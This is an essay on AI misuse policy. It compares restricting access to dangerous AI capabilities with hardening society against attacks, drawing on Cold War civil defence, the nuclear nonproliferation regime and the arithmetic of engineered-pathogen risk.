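# Restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities versus hardening society against attacks

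## The two strategies and the dispute between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, search it for flaws and answer questions about laboratory biology are also useful to criminals and terrorists. Governments, AI companies and researchers can limit the harm in two broad ways. Access restriction keeps a dangerous AI capability away from some or all users. Societal hardening assumes that the capability will spread, and changes the world outside the AI model so that attacks fail more often or do less damage.

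Both strategies can be used against phishing, the sending of fake emails to steal passwords or files. A chatbot that declines to write the fake email is restricting access, while a spam filter that catches the email, whoever or whatever wrote it, is a form of hardening.

A developer can restrict access by keeping a model on its own servers, by training it to refuse certain requests, by offering some abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked (vetted access), or by delaying or withholding a release. Hardening is spread across many groups. Software makers patch flaws, hospitals keep backups, health agencies watch for outbreaks, and governments store vaccines. Restricting access is called "prevention" for short, and hardening is called "mitigation". In climate policy, however, "mitigation" means cutting emissions at the source, and "adaptation" means coping with the warming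 that happens anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) follows the climate usage and calls hardening "adaptation".

Nonproliferation, a term from arms control, is the policy of keeping a capability from spreading to dangerous actors for as long as possible. Hardening aims to produce resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

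Much of the dispute concerns how fast capabilities spread. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Its capabilities depend on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights to itself can filter requests, close accounts and fix faults. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Inexpensive retraining is often enough to remove the model's refusals of harmful requests.

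Diffusion is the spread of a fixed level of capability from its first developer to many actors, as costs fall and other models catch up. Bernardi and colleagues give GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an early example. Training it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

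### An attack, step by step

Bernardi and colleagues divide an AI-enabled harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, that use leads to an initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact. In their running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails (phishing emails tailored to their recipients) to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider impact occurs when a foreign state buys the stolen designs and either builds the weapon or learns how to defeat it.

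Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying" for measures that act before an AI capability is developed or before it diffuses. These measures change which capabilities exist and who has them, and they correspond closely to access restriction. Adaptation covers the stages after diffusion. They define it as lowering the harm that society can expect once a particular AI capability has spread to a particular extent. Adaptation therefore leaves the existing models and the people who have them unchanged, and changes only the rest of the world.

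Adaptive measures avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy it. To avoid the phishing attack, the manufacturer can make staff names and contact details harder to find, or the state can prosecute such attacks so reliably that fewer people try. Prosecution counts as avoidance because the prospect of prison deters people from attacking. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train staff to spot fake emails, and let only a few people open the sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. Remedy reduces the harm from a successful break-in. The manufacturer might plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought.

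A simple product shows what each kind of measure does to the harm:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

The product is a more detailed version of the usual definition of risk. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for example, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The table shows where measures fall on the causal chain and which terms of the product they correspond to.

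| The measure acts before | Strategy | Against phishing | Against an attack on a power grid | Term it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the capability exists | access restriction | train the model to refuse requests for fake emails | leave attack skills out of the model | attempts, chance of success |
| the capability spreads | access restriction | offer the model only as a monitored service | give attack-capable versions only to vetted professionals | attempts, chance of success |
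| someone uses it | hardening (avoid) | hide staff contact details, prosecute offenders | agree across borders to trace and prosecute attackers | attempts |
| the first harm | hardening (defend) | filter email, train staff | patch control software, share warnings | chance of success |
| the wider impact | hardening (remedy) | plant false documents | give hospitals backup power, rehearse restarting the grid | damage per success |

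In a hypothetical case with 1,000 attempts, a 2 percent chance of success and a $50,000 loss from each success, the expected loss is $1 million. Halving any one of these numbers halves the expected loss, and halving all three reduces it to $125,000. Access restriction limits how many people can try and how good their tools are, but its effect fades as the capability spreads. Hardening measures such as the spam filter and the hospital generator work equally well whether the attacker uses a downloaded model or pays for a company's service.

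An average also doesn't show how likely the worst case is. When a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more. For n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with a thousand. Keeping the number of capable attackers small is very valuable in such cases, because a remedy may come too late to matter. It is less valuable against ordinary fraud, where losses add up one victim at a time.

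Some measures stop an attacker outright and still count as hardening. Firms that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and refuse the sale. This restricts access to DNA rather than to the AI model, and it works the same whether the buyer found the sequence with a chatbot or in a journal. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list DNA screening among measures that build resilience, and the Singapore Consensus treats it as part of incident response and resilience.

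### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities scarce. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt ran Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose deterring rival superpowers and reserve nonproliferation for what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

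Their main reason is that attackers often have the advantage. An engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Power and water systems run on software that operators leave unpatched for years or even decades because the plant cannot stop, the vendor has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues exempt software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser, which can be much more resilient.

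From this they derive a rule for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and harmful uses. Technology that favours defence should be allowed to spread widely, while technology that favours offence should be limited if its harm could scale up to a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to limit offence-favouring technology whose harm stays local. They say expert-level help with engineering pathogens should clearly be limited.

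Nonproliferation has three parts. One is compute security, which means controlling the specialised chips that train and run AI models much as states control enriched uranium. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for licences that identify the chips and the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips are at their recorded locations. Firmware could also let a chip estimate its location and shut itself down in a country where it isn't authorised.

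Information security protects model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They argue that keeping out the best state spies could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. The same pillar includes an international agreement against releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists, since no one could undo such a release.

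The pillar of model safeguards, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, covers systems open to the public. Developers train models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, and build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Identity checks let a working virologist past safeguards that stop an anonymous account. Hendrycks and colleagues would also presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause major harm, so that developers keep improving the safeguards without a licensing regime.

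The evidence for the pillars is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point to systems whose safeguards withstood tens of thousands of attempts at circumvention before one succeeded. A year later, Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that models in circulation outperform PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that users can consistently circumvent these models' safeguards. The findings are compatible, since systems differ and a barrier that stops a novice may only slow a skilled team, but the newer one makes it hard to rely heavily on refusals alone. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. However, Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Chip controls should hinder an attacker who has to train a model more than one who can download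 it.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic measures. They use "diffusion" to mean the slow process by which firms and institutions adopt a technology. They have since acknowledged that diffusion has little to do with misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

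Narayanan and Kapoor argue against model safeguards as the main defence because a model lacks the context to recognise an attack. A phishing campaign involves reading social media profiles, choosing targets, writing persuasive messages and using stolen passwords. Most of those tasks look innocent one at a time, and the malicious plan exists only in the attacker's own code. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from fraud. Safeguards will therefore either block legitimate work or miss determined attackers, although Narayanan and Kapoor grant that safeguards make misuse somewhat harder for casual ones. The two want the main defences downstream, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training, and, for biological weapons, at the points where an attacker has to buy materials.

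They also consider nonproliferation unenforceable. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Each fall in cost would require more intrusive surveillance to get the same effect. A society that relied on scarcity would also be brittle, because one leak of weights or one failed safeguard would expose unprotected systems. If most applications ran on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model would affect every application that used it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through many identical copies of Windows. Defenders would also lose tools, because a model that refuses to look for bugs in critical software can't help the people who maintain it.

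Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience measures, such as encouraging open model releases so that defenders everywhere have good tools, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever came about. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. They also object to cost-benefit analyses that rely on estimates of catastrophic risk, because there is no record of similar events or precise model from which to derive the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. On that view, the product of attempts, success and damage is useful for sorting measures, but any numbers put into it for a catastrophe would be guesses.

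In 2026 the two returned to the subject in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but holds that its dangerous capabilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action against the sale of products that are too dangerous. Since Thompson leaves the term loose, Kapoor and Narayanan supply three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

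- It restricts activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal could misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure can count as extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary evaluations before release low on this scale and call export controls on chips modest. They argue that really enforcing nonproliferation would mean going much further, to licences for releasing models and restrictions on open weights. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government once controlled the export of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation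 of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The marks separate the two strategies less clearly than the reply implies. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening of synthetic biology orders, but a legal duty on DNA firms to screen would have two of the marks, since it anticipates harm and burdens companies that have done nothing wrong.

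The reply attributes the neglect of resilience to politics. Resilience requires legislators to allocate money, agencies to work together, and hospitals, schools and utilities to act on the warnings they receive. The US federal government is bad at this kind of coordination because it has accumulated veto points and procedures over decades. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive by comparison, because the executive branch can impose them alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. The International AI Safety Report adds an economic reason, which is that the benefits of resilience are spread across everyone, so each party invests too little in it.

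This candid explanation weakens the case for hardening. A strategy that depends on governments doing what they have long failed to do may not take effect in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not show that the coming years will be different. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but answer that a restriction that gains only a few months leaves society with the same work to do afterwards.

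The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan object that adversaries, especially nation-states, can match frontier capabilities within months, but Hendrycks and colleagues never proposed to stop the strongest states by restricting access. The objection about open weights does apply to their proposal, because a terrorist can download a model as easily as anyone. Both sides also base their arguments on the balance between offence and defence in each field. Narayanan and Kapoor think it favours defenders in software, where automated bug-finding tools have long helped them, and say that restriction would be counterproductive there unless the balance changes. Hendrycks and colleagues think it favours attackers in the cases of pathogens and unpatched control systems. The International AI Safety Report reaches no conclusion about the balance in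 cybersecurity. It cites one study that finds offence ahead in biosecurity, and it says AI may widen that lead, though it also notes that it is hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds attackers back.

### Doing both

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement control over AI capabilities. They expect such control to weaken as more actors, including smaller ones, become able to train powerful models. They list ways safeguards already fail: some developers release models without any, small teams remove them cheaply, and someone may steal or leak the weights. Control also restricts legitimate use, since a filter that blocks virology questions to stop a bioterrorist blocks students and vaccine researchers too.

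Bernardi and colleagues still recommend restricting access for a time. Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, gives society longer to adapt, and frontier systems can meanwhile find and fix software flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. On this view, the value of restriction depends on what defenders do with this time. The weakness is that society can be slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues observe that it took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and a buffer of 3 to 12 months leaves room only for measures that someone has already prepared.

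Two international syntheses published in 2026 give resilience a larger place without claiming that it works. One is the International AI Safety Report, published in February. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor is in its writing group and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. It presents resilience as an additional layer for when safeguards fail, and sorts measures by what they do. Against cyberattacks, for example, multi-factor login helps an organisation resist, dividing its network into sealed segments helps it absorb a break-in, offline backups help it recover, and incident reporting helps it adapt.

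It describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other fields, such as disaster relief and public health, and little concrete evidence exists on how they perform against AI-enabled harm. Measures can also fail when other systems they depend on are disrupted. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Funding has only begun to arrive, with industry-linked initiatives announcing commitments in the tens of millions of dollars.

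The Singapore Consensus of July goes further, adding societal resilience as a "distinct fourth pillar" of safety research to the three in its 2025 edition, which were risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. It argues that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents show that prevention alone is insufficient, and it calls resilience research essential for open-weight models in particular. The change concerns research priorities, and much of the agenda still deals with the models themselves, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data or removing knowledge so thoroughly that retraining cannot restore it. The Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them.

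## Nuclear weapons: stopping their spread or sheltering the population

During the Cold War, governments tried both strategies against nuclear weapons. Civil defence, which includes shelters, warning systems and evacuation, was a form of hardening. It tried to help more people survive an attack without restricting the weapons or the states that had them. Nonproliferation tried to stop more states from getting the bomb. The two strategies dealt with somewhat different dangers. American planners designed shelters for an attack by the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons and which they hoped mainly to deter by threatening to strike back, while nonproliferation dealt with states that might get nuclear weapons later.

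### Shelters in the United States

In the early 1950s, American planners expected an attack by bombers, with hours of warning, and planned to evacuate city centres and shelter whoever stayed behind. The hydrogen bomb upset these plans. One weapon could destroy a city, and a burst at ground level threw up radioactive dust, or fallout, that could kill people more than a hundred miles downwind. Evacuees might drive into it. Ballistic missiles then cut the warning time to about half an hour. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, urged President Eisenhower to spend about $25 billion on shelters, but he declined.

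John F. Kennedy was more willing, and in *Special Message To Congress* (1961) he defended civil defence as insurance in case an enemy miscalculated. He conceded that it would not be cheap and could not guarantee protection from blast in a surprise attack. His programme concentrated on fallout, because the basements and inner corridors of large buildings already gave some protection against it. That July, during the crisis over Berlin, he made the case on television. Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy's Civil Defense Goals Announced* gives the immediate goal as fallout shelter in existing buildings for a quarter of the population, with five days' rations and two weeks' water. In September he told *Life* readers, in *How You Can Survive Fallout* (1961), that the government was surveying all public buildings and marking those with adequate shelter for 50 people or more.

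Building new shelters was harder because it required federal money for schools, hospitals and other community buildings. In 1962 the armed services committees wanted to postpone hearings on this funding until the next Congress, and Kennedy warned them that the delay would hold up local planning. Congress never funded a large building programme.

Kennedy had by then given the shelter programme to the Department of Defense, as he confirmed in his *Letter to Governor Rockefeller on Civil Defense* (1961). Shelters therefore had to compete with missiles and submarines in the department's cost studies.

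### The cost-exchange ratio

In 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered a study of how far the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack. A team led by Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, compared shelters, missile interceptors, bomber defences, submarine hunting and strikes on Soviet missiles still in their silos, looking for the cheapest mix that would keep a given share of the population alive. The team also worked out the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends on offence. If the ratio is above 1, an attacker who keeps spending can exhaust the defender. Kent explains in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), that the team let the Soviet attack adjust to whatever defences the United States built, because a fixed attack would have made the defences look better than they were.

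Fallout shelters were the best value for money. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) priced 240 million shelter places at $5.2 billion. They would save 20 to 30 percent of the population, or 40 to 60 million people, over a wide range of attacks. If the Soviet Union exploded 2,000 megatons over cities alone, shelters would raise the share of the population that survived from 47 to 67 percent.

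Further protection cost much more. Extending blast shelters, which can survive a nearby explosion, from 23 cities to 100 would cost about $12 billion and save another 4 or 5 percent. The team preferred missile interceptors, partly because they also protected factories and partly because nobody knew how many people would reach a blast shelter in time or get out through the rubble afterwards. The study's figures show the same problem of rising cost for interceptors.

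| Share of Americans surviving | Cost of interceptors and related defences to offset 1,000 more pounds of Soviet missile payload | US spending on all defences per dollar of Soviet spending on offence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.6 million | $0.40 |
| 60% | $6.7 million | $0.60 |
| 70% | $9.5 million | $0.80 |
| 80% | $20 million | $1.20 |
| 85% | $33 million | $1.40 |
| 90% | $67 million | $1.70 |

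The last column assumes a Soviet force costing about $37 billion. On these figures, defence was cheaper than offence up to a survival rate of about 75 percent of Americans, and more expensive beyond that. Keeping 70 percent alive would cost $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defence. The study concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost.

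McNamara concluded the opposite. By Kent's account, the charts McNamara saw used revised ratios of American to Soviet spending, about 2 to 1 for 70 percent survival and probably 6 to 1 for 90 percent. At 2 to 1, the Soviet government could add $10 billion of missiles and force the United States to spend $20 billion to keep the same survival rate. McNamara said the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. He also expected critics to point out that 70 percent survival meant about 60 million dead.

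The higher ratios are less certain than the published ones. Kent says that the team overstated Soviet costs in dollars by using the official exchange rate for the rouble, but the 1964 study says it had already priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had made them. The results also depended on the study's decision to leave out money spent before mid-1965, by which time the United States had already paid for much of its missile force. This is one reason why, in the mirror-image calculation, keeping 70 percent of its people alive would have required the Soviet Union to spend $3.20 for every dollar the United States spent.

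The Pentagon dropped damage limitation from its main strategy paper that year. McNamara instead wanted a treaty to curb nationwide defences, so that neither side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited both countries' missile defences, though not their shelters.

### Why most countries did not build

Another argument against civil defence, besides its cost, was that fallout shelters do little against blast and fire. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites government data in which the immediate effects of the explosions cause at least 80 percent of the deaths in large attacks that include cities or industry. The 1964 study had given shelters a larger role partly because it assumed 10-megaton bombs bursting at ground level, which produce a great deal of fallout. Because one warhead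 could destroy a city, a defence that stopped nine in ten could still leave the country devastated.

Critics also feared that shelters would make war more likely. A government that believed its people were safe might take greater risks in a crisis. Its opponent might see a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike and attack before the shelters filled. This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that shelters were useless, since no sane leader would feel safe expecting 60 million deaths. But even useless shelters would make a crisis more dangerous if an opponent overestimated the protection they gave.

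Evacuation raised the same fear more sharply, because emptying the cities is visible and takes days. Planners returned to it in the 1970s as "crisis relocation". As tension rose, people in likely target areas would move to rural "host" counties and stay until the danger passed. In the mid-1970s Senator William Proxmire opened a U.S. congressional hearing on civil preparedness, including evacuation plans, and called it the first such review in over two decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration asked for $4.2 billion over seven years. Many towns and counties refused to take part. Some officials doubted that there would be days of warning or that the roads could carry the traffic, and others thought that planning for nuclear war made it seem acceptable. Congress voted much less than the administration wanted, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave up the scheme in the mid-1980s.

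Defenders of the programme replied that they had never promised to protect everyone. They wanted to reduce deaths, and they thought tens of millions of extra survivors were worth $5 billion even if tens of millions of others died. Their argument is strongest for an attack on missile silos and other military targets, because most people would be far from the explosions and fallout would be the main danger. For such an attack, the low estimates in *The Effects of Nuclear War* are that under 1 percent of Americans would die if everyone had shelter that cut radiation at least 25-fold, and 3 percent if a tenth of the population had little protection.

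McNamara's reasoning does not refute this argument. He asked whether the United States could protect itself well enough to base a strategy on that protection, and it could not. Someone who asks how many lives a few billion dollars would save can accept the same figures and still favor building the fallout shelters. The two questions had different answers because nuclear war was so destructive that even a very effective measure would have left an intolerable result.

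Switzerland did build shelters. Since the 1960s, Swiss law has required owners of new homes to include a shelter or pay towards a public one, and the country now has roughly one shelter place for every inhabitant. Building shelters along with the houses spread the cost over decades and many owners. As a neutral country, Switzerland also had less reason to expect a direct attack than fallout from a war between its neighbours. No superpower would have bought extra missiles to offset Swiss shelters, so the cost-exchange ratio mattered much less. No nuclear war has tested the system, so how well it would protect people can only be estimated.

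### The treaty and its record

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which states began signing in 1968. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All members, including the five, promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

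Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons keep the promise. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the state's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb. For plutonium, the agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms. A state that wants to cheat must divert material from a declared plant or build a secret one, and both are hard to hide.

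Inspection is easier because nuclear power and nuclear weapons need different fuel. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Power reactors typically use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States has therefore sought agreements with nearly 50 countries in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself.

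Export controls cover the equipment. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the whole regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The suppliers tightened their rules after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had provided for peaceful use.

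The regime has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built weapons outside it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enforcement has at times involved military force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) count the treaty's review process among the forums impeded by geopolitical gridlock or the need for consensus.

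South Africa dismantled its small nuclear arsenal, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. It is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the treaty. American security guarantees gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build bombs, nuclear programmes were expensive, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too high. But even if the regime only delayed determined governments, it would still have delayed them by decades, and access restrictions rarely achieve that much.

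### Uranium and model weights

Advocates of AI nonproliferation draw directly on this record. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose tracking advanced chips much as states track enriched uranium. The comparison has some merit. Klyman and Piliero observe that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and that few actors have the machinery to enrich uranium on an industrial scale or the chips to train an advanced model. Chip production is also concentrated. AI Frontiers notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

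Chips are harder to control than uranium, however. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms can eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. More importantly, a trained model's weights can be copied any number of times while the owner keeps the original, whereas a stolen kilogram of plutonium is missing from somebody's inventory and makes one bomb at most. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border are also fairly easy to notice, unlike a file on a hard drive. Pan and Cheng add that when a capable model runs on local hardware, without a connection to the developer, nobody can verify what its user does with it.

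AI also has no equivalent of the division between civil and military nuclear fuel. The system that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so inspectors have no forbidden grade of model to look for. There are also many more places to inspect. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable machine-learning models from 2023, which found that firms had built 51 of them and governments two.

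In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains the difference by imagining that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needed and how enriched that uranium had to be. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and the few plants able to enrich it. As the threshold fell, they would have to watch smaller firms and smaller purchases. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more invasive each year and work less well, because there would be more and more people and materials to track.

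Real nuclear technology did not develop that way. Khan's customers found enrichment easier than their predecessors had, but a centrifuge plant still takes the resources of a state, and physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. In AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

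The uranium comparison still partly holds under her argument. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models of the day, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and export controls can plausibly limit who assembles that many. The same controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival state trying to reach the frontier first, but they do less against terrorists, who need only a capability that was at the frontier a few years earlier.

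A lead in AI may also be worth more to defenders than a lead in nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers notes that even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a country's strategic position, and a newer bomb gives no protection against it. A newer AI model, however, might find the flaws that an older one could exploit, or help design a vaccine. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of preparing society, because someone still has to use the better model to build working defences before the older capability spreads.

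The cost-exchange ratio is the most useful idea from the civil defence debate. For any proposed defence against AI misuse, one can ask how much an attacker would have to spend to get around it, and how steeply the cost of protection rises between stopping most attacks and stopping nearly all of them. McNamara's defences did poorly on this measure because the Soviet Union could afford to respond. Criminals with small budgets usually can't outspend a bank or a software company. But if AI makes each attack much cheaper, a small budget buys many more attempts, and the defender faces something like the Soviet build-up.

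The nonproliferation regime deals with fewer than 200 governments, each with a territory that inspectors can visit and enemies can threaten. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Neither inspection nor deterrence works well against thousands of anonymous users with downloaded AI models.

Delay is still valuable for AI, although restriction can achieve much less of it than it did for nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observe that the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years once it existed, whereas controls on AI would constantly erode. The Cold War offers little guidance on how defenders should use the time they gain from restriction, since governments mostly used the decades gained from nonproliferation for more diplomacy and inspection, not for building shelters.

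The case against mitigation is harder to apply to AI. It depended on weapons that could each kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a defence could save 40 million lives and still look like a failure. By contrast, a bank that blocks 70 percent of fraud attempts has plainly done something useful. Partial protection is harder to rely on when one successful attack could set off a catastrophe. Among the most feared misuses of AI, a contagious pathogen comes closest to that.

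## Engineered pathogens: why harm that spreads by itself favours prevention

A toxic chemical injures the people it reaches, but its victims do not produce more of it. An attacker who wants to hurt twice as many people has to make and release roughly twice as much. This is bounded harm, which is limited by what the attacker puts into each attack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but nobody far from the trains fell ill the following week.

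Like a computer worm, a contagious pathogen copies itself and spreads to new victims without further effort by the attacker. The total harm depends less on how much the attacker released than on how easily the pathogen spreads, how soon doctors notice it and how people respond.

Some biological weapons, such as anthrax, hardly ever spread from one person to another. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people. An anthrax attack is more like a chemical release than an epidemic when it comes to choosing between prevention and mitigation.

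### When one success is enough

Suppose 20 groups try to start an epidemic and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. On average one will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 64 percent by the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If safeguards cut each group's chance to 1 percent, the average falls to 0.2 successes and the chance of at least one success falls to 18 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of each | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
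|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 99.4% |

When each successful attack does a limited amount of damage, the expected total is proportional to the average number of successes. Halving that average halves the damage, whether it starts at ten or at one. But a single release of a pathogen that can spread worldwide may cause most of the damage, because a second release would reach many of the same people. In that case, the total damage depends mainly on whether any attack succeeds.

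This arithmetic supports the case for prevention but also shows its limits. If each group has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, halving the number of groups from 20 to 10 nearly halves the risk. At 5 percent each, the same cut only lowers the risk from 64 to 40 percent, and going from 200 groups to 100 barely changes it. Restricting access therefore helps most while capable attackers are rare.

Real attempts are not fully independent either. Groups that rely on the same AI model or the same published method may all fail or all succeed for the same reason. For a given average chance of success, this makes at least one success less likely and several successes more likely.

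### Why spread also rewards a fast response

Exponential growth also makes mitigation more valuable. If infections double every four days, a response that begins twelve days earlier comes three doublings sooner and faces, for example, 1,000 infections instead of 8,000. Starting twelve days earlier makes no such difference after a chemical release, because most victims are exposed within hours.

The response determines how much of the eightfold gain lasts. If the response makes infections fall at once, the number still to come is roughly proportional to the outbreak's size at that moment, so the final toll is also about eight times smaller. If it only slows the spread, so that infections double every eight days, the early start leaves about 2.8 times fewer infections at any later date while growth continues. If the outbreak never stops growing, it eventually infects most of the people it can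 reach, and the early start will mainly have delayed infections.

Expected harm is the chance of an outbreak multiplied by its damage, so the two effects can be compared directly. Cutting each group's chance from 5 to 1 percent makes an outbreak 3.5 times less likely. Starting an effective response twelve days sooner makes the outbreak up to eight times smaller. With these invented numbers, mitigation reduces expected harm more than prevention does, so contagion alone isn't enough reason to favour prevention.

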